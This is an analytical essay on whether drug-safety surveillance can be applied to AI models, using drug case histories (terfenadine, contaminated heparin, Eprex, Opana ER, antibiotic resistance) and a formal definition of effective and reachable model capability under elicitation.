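# Fixed Drugs and Elicitable AI Models: A Limit of the Pharmacovigilance Analogy

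## Drug safety surveillance and the case for applying it to AI models

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines, mainly after a regulator has approved them for sale. It depends on reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. When someone falls ill while taking a medicine, any of them can describe the case to a public authority, whose staff compare it with other cases involving the same product. Since 2021, researchers and later US government advisers have proposed monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) systems in much the same way.

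Monitoring AI models after release, as regulators do with drugs, is appealing because nobody can test a model in advance against everything that millions of users will ask of it. But the proposal meets an objection that drug regulators rarely face. A drug contains the same active ingredient in its tenth year on the market as in its first. An AI model can also stay unchanged, yet people keep finding ways to make it do things that nobody could make it do when it was released.

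### What clinical trials miss

Companies test a new drug on volunteers before applying for approval, but these trials are small compared with the population that will later take the drug. According to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024), they generally have no more than 3,000 participants.

Suppose a drug damages the liver of one user in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in a trial, the chance that none of them suffers the damage is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74 per cent. Most such trials would therefore end without a case, and an investigator who did see one would have no good way to tell whether the drug caused it. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a trial of this size with no cases rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer liver damage.

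Trials also tend to leave out some of the kinds of patients who later take the drug. Balendran and colleagues mention the very young and the old, people with several illnesses, and people who take other medicines at the same time. A six-month trial also cannot detect a harm that takes three years to develop. Once a drug is approved, doctors may prescribe it off-label, which means for an illness, at a dose or to a group of patients that the approval does not cover. This is legal in most countries, and it exposes people to the drug under conditions that the trials may never have examined.

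For these reasons, regulators treat approval as the start of a second period of study. European rules, for instance, require companies to submit updated safety reports at set points in a drug's life. *Machine learning model combining features from algorithms with different analytical methodologies* (2018), which describes an attempt to detect adverse drug reactions automatically in hospital records, cites an estimate that these reactions cost $75 billion a year in the United States alone.

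### One suspected reaction, from report to warning

Suppose a seventy-year-old woman starts a new blood-pressure drug and six weeks later her skin turns yellow. Her doctor suspects the drug and stops it, and her liver recovers within a month. The doctor cannot be sure of the cause, because she had also taken an antibiotic. This is a suspected adverse reaction, where an adverse reaction is a harmful, unintended response to a medicine.

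The doctor files a spontaneous report anyway. This is an unsolicited report of a suspected adverse reaction from a clinician, patient or company. The form has fields for the drug's name, dose and batch number, the dates of treatment and the reason for it, what happened and how it ended, and what else the patient was taking. In the United States the doctor can send it through MedWatch, the reporting programme of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it goes into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The European Medicines Agency runs a similar database, EudraVigilance. Many national authorities also forward their reports to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains.

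To make the reports comparable, coders translate each description into a standard term from a medical dictionary, MedDRA. "Went yellow" in one report and "jaundice" in another can then count as the same event.

One report is weak evidence, but if forty more arrive over the following year from doctors who don't know each other, the regulator's staff have a signal. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to investigate. Staff may notice the pattern by reading the reports, or software may flag it. *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports* (2017) describes a EudraVigilance method for spotting sudden rises in reports. The method picked up 8 of 13 past safety concerns.

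Assessors next judge whether the drug caused the illness or merely preceded it. The woman's recovery after her doctor stopped the drug (a dechallenge) is some evidence that the drug was the cause. Giving her the drug again to see whether the reaction returns (a rechallenge) would provide better evidence, but few doctors would risk it in a patient with a damaged liver. Assessors also look for other explanations, then place each case in one of six categories. Four rate the likelihood that the drug was the cause as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely", and the other two are for cases that nobody can yet classify or assess. The woman's case might be rated only "possible" because of the antibiotic, while cases in patients who took nothing else would be stronger evidence. Balendran and colleagues add that assessment can also clear a drug and keep it on the market if another medicine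 better explains the cases.

If the link holds up, the label usually changes. The European document for doctors, the Summary of Product Characteristics, groups known reactions by frequency, from "very common" (at least one user in ten) to "very rare" (fewer than one in 10,000). A reaction that affects one in 10,000 counts as "rare". Doctors who read the new entry can order liver tests or choose a different drug. If the harm outweighs the benefit, the regulator or the company takes the drug off the market.

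In all of this work, assessors treat every report on a drug as evidence about one product. They can identify what each patient took from the name and batch number on the form, and they can assume that it was the same substance each time.

### What people can change around an AI model

The AI models discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, including computer code. A model consists of its weights, which are numbers learned in training that stay the same until someone changes them. Using a model usually leaves its weights unchanged.

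A family types a request, called a prompt, into an AI model to plan a week's rail holiday for four people on a fixed budget. With a one-line prompt, the model returns a list of pretty cities. If the prompt includes the dates, the children's ages and the budget, and asks for the costs to be added up day by day, the model returns something close to a plan, though some of the trains in it may not exist.

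Tools deal with part of that weakness. A tool is outside software that the model can call on, such as a calculator or a timetable search that lets it check whether the 9.40 runs on Sundays. The family could go further with a scaffold (some sources say "harness"), which is software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a loop for working in steps. Inside a scaffold, the model can draft a route, look up every connection, record the ones that fail and try again until the whole week fits together. The family could also pay for more test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, and have the model draft fifty plans and keep the cheapest.

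A travel agency with the same problem might go further and fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model on a small set of additional data, here a few thousand of the agency's own itineraries. Unlike everything the family did, it changes the model's weights.

Researchers use "elicitation" for any way of drawing a capability out of a model, including prompting, scaffolding, tool access, fine-tuning and more compute. A model's effective capability is what it can do with a particular set-up and budget. The family's model planned holidays poorly with a one-line prompt and decently inside a scaffold, and next year someone may publish a scaffold that improves it further. People can use the same methods to make a model better at finding security holes in other people's software.

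How much of this an outsider can do depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can log use and withdraw access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter its weights.

### Who wants to transfer the method, and why

The idea of monitoring AI for harm, as is done with drugs, came first from medicine. In 2021 Peter Embi, a specialist in medical informatics, proposed the term "algorithmovigilance", modeled on pharmacovigilance, for monitoring the harmful effects of algorithms in health care. Three years later Balendran and colleagues adopted the term and worked out what it would involve. They begin by objecting that hospitals monitor AI mostly with automated statistical tests on error rates, which can detect a change in a system's performance without showing why it happened or how it affected patients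 and staff. A nurse or doctor who spots a mistake may have nowhere to report it.

Their remedy is fairly similar to the way the yellow-skinned patient's case was handled. Anyone in contact with a system, including patients, could report an "adverse AI-system reaction". The form would record the system's version, the hardware, how the hospital prepared its data and the events that led up to the error. Instead of dechallenge and rechallenge, engineers would try to reproduce the error, then remove or swap components one at a time to find the cause. It might be the model, but it might equally be a scanner or software that supplies the model's data. Each system would come with a leaflet listing its known failures by frequency and seriousness.

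Balendran and colleagues anticipate the common objection that AI models are black boxes. They reply that drugs sometimes are too, since doctors prescribed paracetamol widely for decades on an understanding of its workings that researchers have since revised. People can count a product's harms without knowing the mechanism behind them. They propose a programme but do not report a trial of it. The programme suits the systems they have in mind, which are mostly tools with one clinical job, such as reading retinal images for signs of diabetic disease. They concede that developers can update an AI system far more easily than a company can update a drug, and that programmes like MedWatch may not suffice for products that keep evolving.

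The case for applying this kind of surveillance to general-purpose models, which can plan a holiday or write a program on request, came from policy. In November 2023 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the US President, issued a recommendation titled "Improve Monitoring of Emerging Risks from AI through Adverse Event Reporting", according to the archive list in *NAIAC* (2025), published by the US standards institute, NIST. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called such reporting "a critical first step" towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation, and cited the American vaccine reporting system, VAERS, as one system to model it on.

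Gailmard, Spence and colleagues make the fullest argument in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025). They say regulators face two kinds of ignorance about AI. Regulators know that they don't know how a model will behave in a sensitive setting such as a hospital, and there are also capabilities and uses that nobody has yet thought to ask about. Tests before release can partly address the first kind but hardly address the second. Developers know much more than governments do and have commercial reasons not to share it. A duty to report would give governments some of that knowledge. Gailmard and colleagues prefer this to heavier schemes such as licensing or FDA-style approval (which Carpenter and Ezell have examined for AI), partly because the agencies concerned are short of money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for 2024, when Amazon alone was investing $4 billion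 in the AI developer Anthropic.

They would begin by requiring reports of a narrow class of severe events and leaving the rest voluntary, because a broad duty would overwhelm the agency with poor data. They call this passive surveillance, in which the authority waits for others to come forward. The California report calls much the same arrangement "proactive". "Passive" is closer to how spontaneous reporting of drug reactions works. Such a system depends on someone having both a reason to report and something to report.

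*Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a shorter policy brief from the same group at Stanford HAI, notes that models such as GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek have continued to surprise their developers after release with what they can do. The brief explicitly gives this as the main reason to set up a reporting system.

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, develops this idea furthest. Current rules mostly single out models by the amount of computation used to train them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) objects that such rules miss much of a model's capability, which now arises after training, when people let the model reason for longer, place it in a scaffold with tools and memory, or compress it to run on ordinary hardware. Ansari therefore looks to older monitoring regimes and concludes from drug surveillance that regulators should watch "the deployed system as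 actually used", not the system as it stood at release. Ansari also draws on FAERS and EudraVigilance to argue that a public authority can run the reporting itself, which helps when the company deploying the AI has something to hide, and that the reporting system should be designed to pick out a few serious cases from many trivial ones.

*Beyond Training* defines a deployed system as the model together with its tools and scaffolding. This affects the comparison with drugs, because one set of weights can be part of many systems at once, and each system can change within a week. Ansari considers banks' monitoring of suspicious payments closer in structure than drug surveillance, and says that none of the older regimes can be applied to AI unchanged.

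### The warning, and the argument that grows out of it

Some people who compare AI to drugs also doubt the comparison. In February 2025, 29 researchers met in Hanover for a design-thinking workshop on trustworthy AI in health care, where they repeatedly looked to the pharmaceutical industry for guidance. One argued that AI in medicine should face tests as rigorous as the laboratory work and randomised trials that precede a drug's approval. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research*, the paper from the workshop, Bürger, Besouw and colleagues (2026) endorse the comparison as a rough guide but warn against pressing it too far. Drugs typically have stable, well-defined chemical compositions, whereas AI systems may change through software updates, retraining, shifts in the data they receive, or the way a clinic adapts them, so "the intervention itself is not necessarily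 fixed". Bürger, Besouw and colleagues think researchers can still measure how such a system affects patients, but that the studies become harder to design and interpret.

Bürger and colleagues offer this as a reflection on workshop discussions, without measurements. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) raises a related doubt about borrowing from clinical research and aviation: AI capability changes so quickly that what pre-release auditors have to assess keeps changing.

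A regulator could meet part of the Hanover warning by forbidding changes. Medical regulators already lean that way, since, as Balendran and colleagues note, they mainly approve "locked" AI systems, which the maker may not alter after approval. Locking the weights would stop retraining and updates. It would do nothing about elicitation, because the family with the rail holiday never touched the weights. The argument against the transfer starts from this point and adds a claim about who is doing the eliciting:

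1. An approved drug stays the same. The regulator approves a particular substance, and the company goes on selling that substance.

2. A released model's effective capabilities grow. People find better prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning methods and can afford more compute, so they get more out of the model even if its developer never changes it.

3. Surveillance by counting harms needs an object that stays comparable over time. The forty-first report adds to the first forty only if it concerns the same thing.

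4. Some users drive the growth and hide its results. The patient with jaundice wants her doctor to know about it, whereas someone who has coaxed a model into writing working attack code has every reason to keep quiet.

Therefore, surveillance of this kind fails for AI models.

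## What stays fixed in a drug after approval

Whether an approved drug stays the same depends on what "the drug" means. People use the phrase for at least four things:

- the molecule, meaning the active substance itself;
- the manufactured product, which also includes the inactive ingredients, the packaging and anything else that got in at the factory;
- the drug's effect in a particular body, which varies with the patient's liver, illnesses and other medicines;
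- the way people use it, including the dose, the purpose and whether they swallow it or inject it.

Only a drug's molecule is strictly fixed after approval, and that is more or less by definition, since altering it makes a different substance. The product, its effect and its use can all change under the same name, and patients have died as a result.

### The same molecule alongside other medicines

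Terfenadine, an antihistamine that relieved hay fever without making people drowsy, went on sale in the United States in 1985. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how drug developers predict human doses, explains why it looked safe. An enzyme called CYP3A4 converts nearly all of a swallowed dose into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy. Any terfenadine that escapes conversion can block hERG, a channel that heart cells use to reset electrically after each beat. A heart that resets too slowly can fall into torsades de pointes, a fast, irregular rhythm that is sometimes fatal. In most patients who take nothing else, too little unconverted terfenadine remains to matter.

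Ketoconazole, an antifungal medicine, blocks the enzyme CYP3A4. If, for illustration, the enzyme normally removes 99 per cent of each dose of terfenadine before it reaches the bloodstream, and ketoconazole cuts this to 90 per cent, ten times as much terfenadine reaches the heart. The antibiotic erythromycin and some constituents of grapefruit juice also block the enzyme.

Tests of terfenadine alone were unlikely to reveal this, because laboratory animals and people both clear it efficiently when they take nothing else. Developers at the time also had no routine laboratory test for this kind of effect on the heart.

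The first published case involving ketoconazole appeared in 1990, five years after terfenadine's American launch, and the FDA added a prominent warning to the label in 1992. *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* describes how reports in the FDA's database linked the arrhythmias to high blood levels of terfenadine, caused by interactions, liver disease or overdose. Honig and colleagues then ran clinical studies of terfenadine together with known enzyme blockers. The FDA eventually asked the manufacturer to withdraw terfenadine, partly because it had approved fexofenadine as a safer alternative. Terfenadine left the American market in 1998, about thirteen years after its launch.

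Terfenadine remained in use elsewhere. Mu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Torsade de pointes associated with long-term antiretroviral drugs*, describe a woman in Beijing who had taken the same HIV medicines for twelve years, including ritonavir, which also blocks CYP3A4. A doctor prescribed terfenadine for her hives, and three days later she lost consciousness with the same arrhythmia. None of these drugs had changed, but she had never taken them together before.

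### A changed product under the same name

Heparin prevents blood from clotting, and hospitals use it in surgery and dialysis. Manufacturers extract it from the intestines of pigs and cattle as a mixture of sugar chains of different lengths. No two batches contain exactly the same mixture, so even the term "the molecule" is slightly loose for heparin.

For many years inspectors checked heparin mainly by measuring how well it stopped clotting. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* points out that relying on this test meant assuming an impure batch would be weaker. In 2007 and 2008, hospitals received batches containing oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a substance that also slows clotting, so the batches could pass the test. In some patients the contaminant also set off a chain of reactions in the blood that made their blood pressure collapse.

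In 2008, American health authorities received several alerts about severe reactions in dialysis patients. Companies recalled heparin in the United States and then in Europe, and by June chemists had identified the contaminant, according to *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization*. Because the substance does not occur in nature, investigators concluded that someone had added it deliberately. According to *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, this happened in the first steps of production, before the heparin was purified.

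Death counts from the heparin contamination differ widely. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* gives more than 100 deaths in North America alone, and *Heparin Mimetics* says the contamination "potentially" led to 246 recorded deaths. The counts probably differ in part because it is hard to tell a death caused by the contaminant from the death of a very ill patient who happened to be on heparin.

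Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014), in *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, think it likely that millions of Americans received contaminated heparin. If two million did, the 785 serious reports would amount to about one for every 2,500 patients. At one Brazilian hospital, chemists found that the contaminant made up about 5 per cent of the heparin by mass, yet none of the patients who received it had an allergic reaction or a sudden fall in blood pressure. Laboratory tests showed that the contaminant in those vials could not start the harmful reaction, perhaps because it had partly broken down in transport or storage.

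Eprex took much longer to understand. It is a brand of epoetin alfa, a manufactured version of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, and kidney patients in Europe have used it since 1988. In 1998 the manufacturer replaced the human albumin that kept the hormone stable with polysorbate 80 and glycine, because of fears that albumin, a blood protein, might transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease.

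Some patients then developed antibodies that neutralised both the injected hormone and their own. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and they came to depend on transfusions. According to *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis*, doctors reported only three cases linked to epoetin in its first few years, and cases peaked in 2001. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* dates the peak to 2002–2003. In 2002, four years after the change of ingredients, European authorities told doctors to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of patients with chronic kidney disease.

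The rates collected in *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* help explain the delay. Between 1998 and 2003, estimates for Eprex ran as high as 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years, compared with at most 0.2 for Epogen and Procrit, American brands of the same active substance. Even at the highest Eprex rate, more than twenty times that of the American brands, a clinic with 200 patients on the drug would have expected only one case in about eleven years, so no single doctor could have seen the pattern. Heparin, by contrast, harmed patients soon after they received it, often during dialysis, so staff had good reason to suspect something they had just given.

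Researchers still disagree about what went wrong with Eprex. The polysorbate may have drawn substances out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, which then provoked the immune system. Or the new mixture may have been less stable when warm, so that the hormone clumped. The manufacturer later switched to coated stoppers, and the condition became rare again. Regulators could act before the mechanism was settled because they saw that the cases clustered in one brand and one way of injecting it.

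If "the drug" means the product, premise 1 is false for both heparin and Eprex. Investigators could recover because they could date the change and separate the affected products from the rest.

### Tablets that users alter

Opana ER is a slow-release tablet of the opioid painkiller oxymorphone. The FDA approved it in 2006. Some people crushed the tablets to snort them, or dissolved and injected them, to get the drug all at once. The manufacturer, Endo, designed a new version to resist this and began selling it in February 2012.

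*Thrombotic Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* (Marder, Kirschke and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened next in Tennessee. On 13 August 2012 a kidney specialist told the state health department about three drug users with a disorder in which clots form in small blood vessels and red cells break up. Normally about one person in 100,000 develops it each year. The department asked dialysis centres, infectious disease specialists and the regional poison centre to look for more cases. By the end of October it had found 15, none of them fatal. The earliest had been diagnosed on 16 April.

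Fourteen of the 15 said they had injected the new tablets. Investigators compared the 15 with 28 people from a methadone clinic who had also injected drugs in the previous six months, and counted eight of these as having injected the new tablets. The odds ratio was 35 (14 × 20 divided by 1 × 8). This estimate is very imprecise because there were so few patients (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 312), but even 3.9 is a strong association. The FDA issued a statement on 11 October, eight months after the new tablets went on sale.

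Marder and colleagues could not say which ingredient was responsible. They suspected polyethylene oxide, an inactive ingredient in the new version that had lowered platelet counts when injected into rats. But reformulated OxyContin, another opioid, also contained it, and nobody had reported similar cases with that drug.

The day the specialist called the Tennessee health department, Endo petitioned the FDA to declare that it had withdrawn the original Opana ER for safety reasons. Such a finding would have kept generic copies of the old tablet off the market. The FDA refused in May 2013. Karst (2013), in *FDA Determines Original OPANA ER Not Discontinued for Safety Reasons*, quotes the agency's reasoning that although the new tablets resisted crushing better, "certain data suggest" that people could prepare them for injection more easily than the old ones. In April 2013, the FDA had reached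 the opposite conclusion about OxyContin, accepting that the new version had properties likely to deter abuse and that the company had withdrawn the original for safety reasons (FDA, 2013).

So the FDA had evidence of the problem fifteen months after launch, but it did not ask Endo to take the new tablets off the market until June 2017. FDA (2017) said that abuse had shifted significantly from snorting to injecting after the reformulation, and that outside advisers had voted 18 to 8 that the benefits no longer outweighed the risks. The agency had never tried to take an opioid painkiller off the market because of the consequences of abuse. Endo agreed to withdraw the tablets the following month.

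The FDA also cited an HIV outbreak that it associated with the reformulated product, but that link is less clear. In January 2015, health workers in Indiana traced 11 infections to a rural county that normally had fewer than five a year. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) reports 135 diagnoses by 21 April in a community of 4,200 people. All 108 patients who reported injecting drugs had injected oxymorphone, and they often shared syringes. But Conrad and colleagues say that the tablets were most often not designed to resist crushing. If Conrad and colleagues are right, the outbreak is informative about injecting oxymorphone but not very informative about the new formulation. The Tennessee cases are much better evidence against the formulation.

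Before the FDA asked for the withdrawal, it had already published advice that treated users as likely to adapt. FDA's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015) recommends that manufacturers try to defeat their own products in the laboratory, first with simple methods and then with sophisticated ones, until they succeed. It suggests asking people who abuse opioids how they would do it. It also recommends that labels describe this work only in general terms, so that they do not become instructions.

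The next question is whether a tampered tablet is still worth abusing. Volunteers take it and rate how much they like the effect on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. Let C be the average peak rating for an ordinary opioid tablet and T the average for the new one after tampering. The manufacturer should show that

C − T > δ(C − 50),

where δ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that it chooses in advance. If C is 80 and δ is 0.3, the new tablet has to score more than 9 points lower, which means below 71.

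The recommendations are not binding, but the FDA requires studies after approval for any opioid whose label claims the drug deters abuse, because "with time, abusers may adapt to abuse-deterrent technologies". If they do, the agency may require a new label. It also warns that making a tablet hard to snort may lead people to inject it instead, which is more dangerous because it can spread infections.

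Evidence that abuse-deterrent opioid tablets reduce harm overall is mixed. In *Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018*, DiPrete, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) compared 7,969 insured patients who started one with similar patients on other long-acting opioids. New diagnoses of opioid use disorder were about 40 per cent less frequent in the first six weeks, but the advantage then disappeared. Follow-up began with each patient's own prescription, so this pattern does not show that users learned to get around the deterrent. DiPrete and colleagues also note that studies of people who use drugs illicitly have generally found less non-medical use of the reformulated products.

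### When the target changes

An antibiotic acts on bacteria inside the patient, and bacteria evolve. If one cell in a billion carries a gene that protects it, the drug kills the competing cells and leaves that one free to multiply. The next patient may catch the protected strain without ever having taken the drug. The treatment then no longer works, even though neither the molecule nor the human body has changed.

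Resistance can develop quickly. British doctors began using methicillin around 1960 against staphylococci that penicillin could no longer kill, and in 1961 the bacteriologist Patricia Jevons reported strains that resisted methicillin too. Resistance developed more slowly in gonorrhoea, for which American guidelines recommended ciprofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone antibiotic, from 1993. Among heterosexual men in a national monitoring programme, the share of infections resistant to fluoroquinolones rose from 0.6 per cent in 2001 to 6.7 per cent in the first half of 2006. In April 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending any fluoroquinolone for gonorrhoea.

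The CDC learned this by collecting bacteria from clinics at regular intervals and testing the drugs against them in a laboratory, rather than by counting spontaneous reports. A doctor whose patient fails to recover may suspect missed tablets, a wrong diagnosis or a new infection as well as resistance. The monitoring programme repeatedly measured how well an unchanged molecule worked against changing bacteria.

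### A fixed property with varying effects

The concept of a capacity, a power to make something happen, offers a way to describe what these drugs have in common. In *Nature's capacities and their measurement*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright (1994) argues that a statement such as "aspirin relieves headaches" ascribes a capacity to aspirin. Followers of David Hume instead treat the statement as a report of a regularity, that headaches tend to go away after people take aspirin. Scientists can measure a capacity if they can set up suitable conditions.

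Cartwright (2002), in *What makes a capacity a disposition?*, uses gravity as an example. A body of mass M has the capacity to attract another body, of mass m at a distance r, with a force of GMm/r², where G is a constant. It has this capacity because it has mass. The force it actually exerts also depends on m and r, so if the other body moves twice as far away, the force drops to a quarter even though M has not changed.

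Terfenadine's chemical structure gives it the capacity to block the hERG channel. How much it blocks the channel in a given patient depends on how much of the drug reaches the heart, which depends on the patient's enzymes and other medicines. A label that says a reaction affects one user in 10,000 is therefore describing a regularity that holds for a certain population taking the drug in certain ways. If more of those people took ketoconazole, the rate would rise even though terfenadine's capacities had stayed the same. By contrast, when the manufacturer of Eprex changed its composition, the new product had a capacity to provoke antibodies that the old one largely lacked.

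Drug regulators benefit from the fact that people use a medicine under a limited range of conditions, which mostly change slowly. A drug with a fixed composition also has fixed capacities, as premise 1 could be taken to mean, but that doesn't explain why surveillance works. Whenever an unexpected effect appears, someone can say that the drug had the capacity all along and that the right conditions had not yet occurred, and one could say the same of an AI model's weights. If fixed capacities were enough for surveillance to work, it would work for anything with a stable structure.

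### A more careful version of the premise

Premise 1 should therefore make a narrower claim:

*The composition of an approved drug is fixed within limits that manufacturers and regulators can check. Human biology changes slowly. New effects come mostly from new exposures, which investigators can list and study.*

An exposure here means a particular kind of patient taking a particular product at some dose, by some route and alongside other medicines. With 1,000 drugs there are 499,500 possible pairs, and even more combinations of three. Knowledge of mechanisms greatly reduces the number that need testing. Once researchers knew that the enzyme CYP3A4 kept terfenadine out of the bloodstream, they did not have to test terfenadine with every other medicine. They could check whether each one blocked that enzyme, and they can do the same for future drugs. The woman in Beijing suffered an interaction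 that pharmacologists could have predicted from what they had learned in the 1990s.

Human biology changes slowly, which matters just as much. People still have the enzyme they had in 1985, so a study of terfenadine from thirty years ago still helps a doctor today. Later reports fit the earlier knowledge. *Torsade de pointes and systemic azole antifungal agents* examined twenty years of reports to the World Health Organization about ketoconazole's class of medicines. Most cases of the arrhythmia involved other suspected or interacting drugs, and about half began within a week of starting the antifungal. Spontaneous reports are uneven evidence, a limitation noted in the paper, but a doctor can use this pattern to decide which patients to watch and when.

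The word "mostly" is harder to defend. Terfenadine, heparin, Eprex and Opana ER are famous because something went badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all new drug effects comes from exposures that somebody could have listed. They support only the weaker claim that investigators could usually work out afterwards which exposure mattered, which is enough for surveillance that aims to limit a harm after the first victims.

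The claim that a drug's composition stays within limits that regulators can check depends on how good the checks are. The contaminated heparin passed a test designed on the assumption that nobody would add a substitute with similar activity. Modern chemical analysis detects that contaminant easily, but somebody who wanted to cheat again would look for a substance that the newer tests also miss. Quality control works well against accidents and ageing machinery but is less reliable against a supplier who studies the test.

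Antibiotics violate the premise more clearly. Human biology may change slowly, but using an antibiotic can change the bacteria within a few years. The damage is limited in one respect, because resistance makes the drug less effective at what it was approved to do without giving it new effects. Doctors also know in advance what kind of change to look for. Even so, nobody can assume that a trial from 1993 describes what the drug will do to an infection today, so testing has to continue.

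Opana ER is probably the most awkward case, because the new exposures came from people trying to get around the design. People can swallow, snort, smoke or inject an opioid, and investigators can list these few routes. The methods of preparing a tablet are more open-ended, which is why the FDA expects its assessments to go out of date. Nobody can get more than 40 milligrams of oxymorphone out of a 40-milligram tablet, but that limit applies only to the opioid. In Tennessee the harm may have come from an ingredient meant to make the tablet harder to abuse, and in Indiana the virus came from other people's syringes.

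## What it means for an AI model to have a capability

The argument's second premise is that people get more out of a released model over time, even if its weights stay the same. To judge this premise, we need to know what it means for a model to be able to do something. Someone who saw only how the family's model answered a one-line prompt would say that it can't plan holidays, but someone who saw what it produced inside a scaffold would disagree.

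### Effective and reachable capability

Take a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking them, say 100 holiday briefs and a checker that passes a plan only if every train exists and the total stays within the budget. The model's effective capability is the share of the tasks it completes on average:

C(w, e, b)

Here w is the weights, e is the elicitation method (the prompt, scaffold, tools and any fine-tuning), and b is the budget, in money or tokens, for setting up and running the method. The definition uses an average because models usually produce text partly at random, so the same set-up may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

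Fine-tuning changes the weights, so w means the weights as released, and fine-tuning counts as part of e. Someone who downloads a model starts from w and pays for any further work.

Now let E(t) be the set of methods that people know at date t. Reachable capability is the best result that any of them can give within the budget:

R(w, t, b) = the maximum of C(w, e, b) over all methods e in E(t)

Suppose the only known method at release completes 12 of the 100 briefs. A year later someone publishes a scaffold that completes 41, and then another appears that completes only 30. Reachable capability rises from 12 to 41 and stays there, because nobody has to use the worse scaffold. If people only add to the list of methods, the best method at date t is still on the list at any later date t′, so R(w, t′, b) ≥ R(w, t, b). A bigger budget can't lower R either, as long as people may leave some of it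 unspent.

This result follows almost directly from the definition. It doesn't show that R rises, since a model could reach its limit in the week of its release. Any rise has to be measured, and a maximum is hard to measure because the best observed score may be partly luck. If 100 methods all have a true success rate of 30 per cent and testers try each on 50 fresh tasks, the highest score will be about 46 per cent. Testers therefore need to run the top-scoring method again on new tasks before they trust its score.

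A new set-up can also do worse than an old one on the same budget, even if it could do better with a larger budget. The theoretical paper *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) gives an example equivalent to guessing whether two tossed coins match. A system that sees only one coin will be right half the time, however long it reasons. Its successor sees both coins and could always be right, but within the budget it can only run a rule that gets the answer backwards, so it is always wrong. Liu uses such cases to separate what extra computation can do from what new information or tools can do. The cases also show why R depends on people keeping the old methods, since someone with both systems still scores 50 per cent, but someone whose supplier has replaced the first with the second scores zero.

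### When reachable capability can fall

People sometimes lose access to methods they know. The provider of a hosted model can retire it, stop offering fine-tuning or raise the price beyond what users can afford. Access to an open-weight model is much harder to take away, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

A provider can also tighten its safeguards by putting a filter in front of a hosted model. A prompt that worked last month may then stop working, although the weights are the same and everyone still knows the prompt. C would need a fourth term to represent the software around the weights, and R can fall when that software changes. Philosophers would say that the filter masks the ability, much as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. Someone who steals the weights and runs them without the filter can use the ability again.

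The tasks may change too. If the task is to find security holes in a web browser, the browser's maker will fix the holes that people report, and the same model with the same scaffold may find fewer next year, just as an old antibiotic cures fewer infections. R is therefore comparable between dates only for a fixed set of tasks, and results on that set don't show what the model can do in uses that nobody thought to include.

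### Other definitions

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues define three kinds of capability. They apply them to AI systems, meaning a model together with its standing instructions, scaffolding prompts and any database it searches. Their definitions rest on "affordances", the resources and opportunities for action that a system has, such as access to the internet:

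- absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances at all;
- contextual capabilities are what it could do now, with the affordances it has;
- reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do after obtaining more affordances from where it stands.

A model in cold storage has absolute capabilities but no contextual ones. GPT-4, for example, may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, so adding them is one of its reachable capabilities.

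"Reachable" thus means something different in their framework, where the system itself obtains the extra resources. R measures what people could elicit from a model using methods they know and have the resources to use. C(w, e, b) is close to a contextual capability, and R lies between a contextual and an absolute one.

Sharkey and colleagues say that even absolute capabilities, which don't depend on what anyone knows or can afford, differ from one prompt to another, because a new prompt makes a new system although the weights stay constant. If so, a regulator can't study them once and for all. They conclude that auditors should look again whenever a developer changes the standing instructions, the database or the tools. This works for changes the developer makes, but it misses improvements by outsiders, such as someone who writes a better scaffold at home and doesn't ask for an audit.

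Allowing "any affordances at all" is also very generous. If someone connects a weak model to a strong one and has it forward every question, the weak model counts as able to do whatever the strong one can. A definition needs a way to distinguish the model's own successes from those it gets from other systems.

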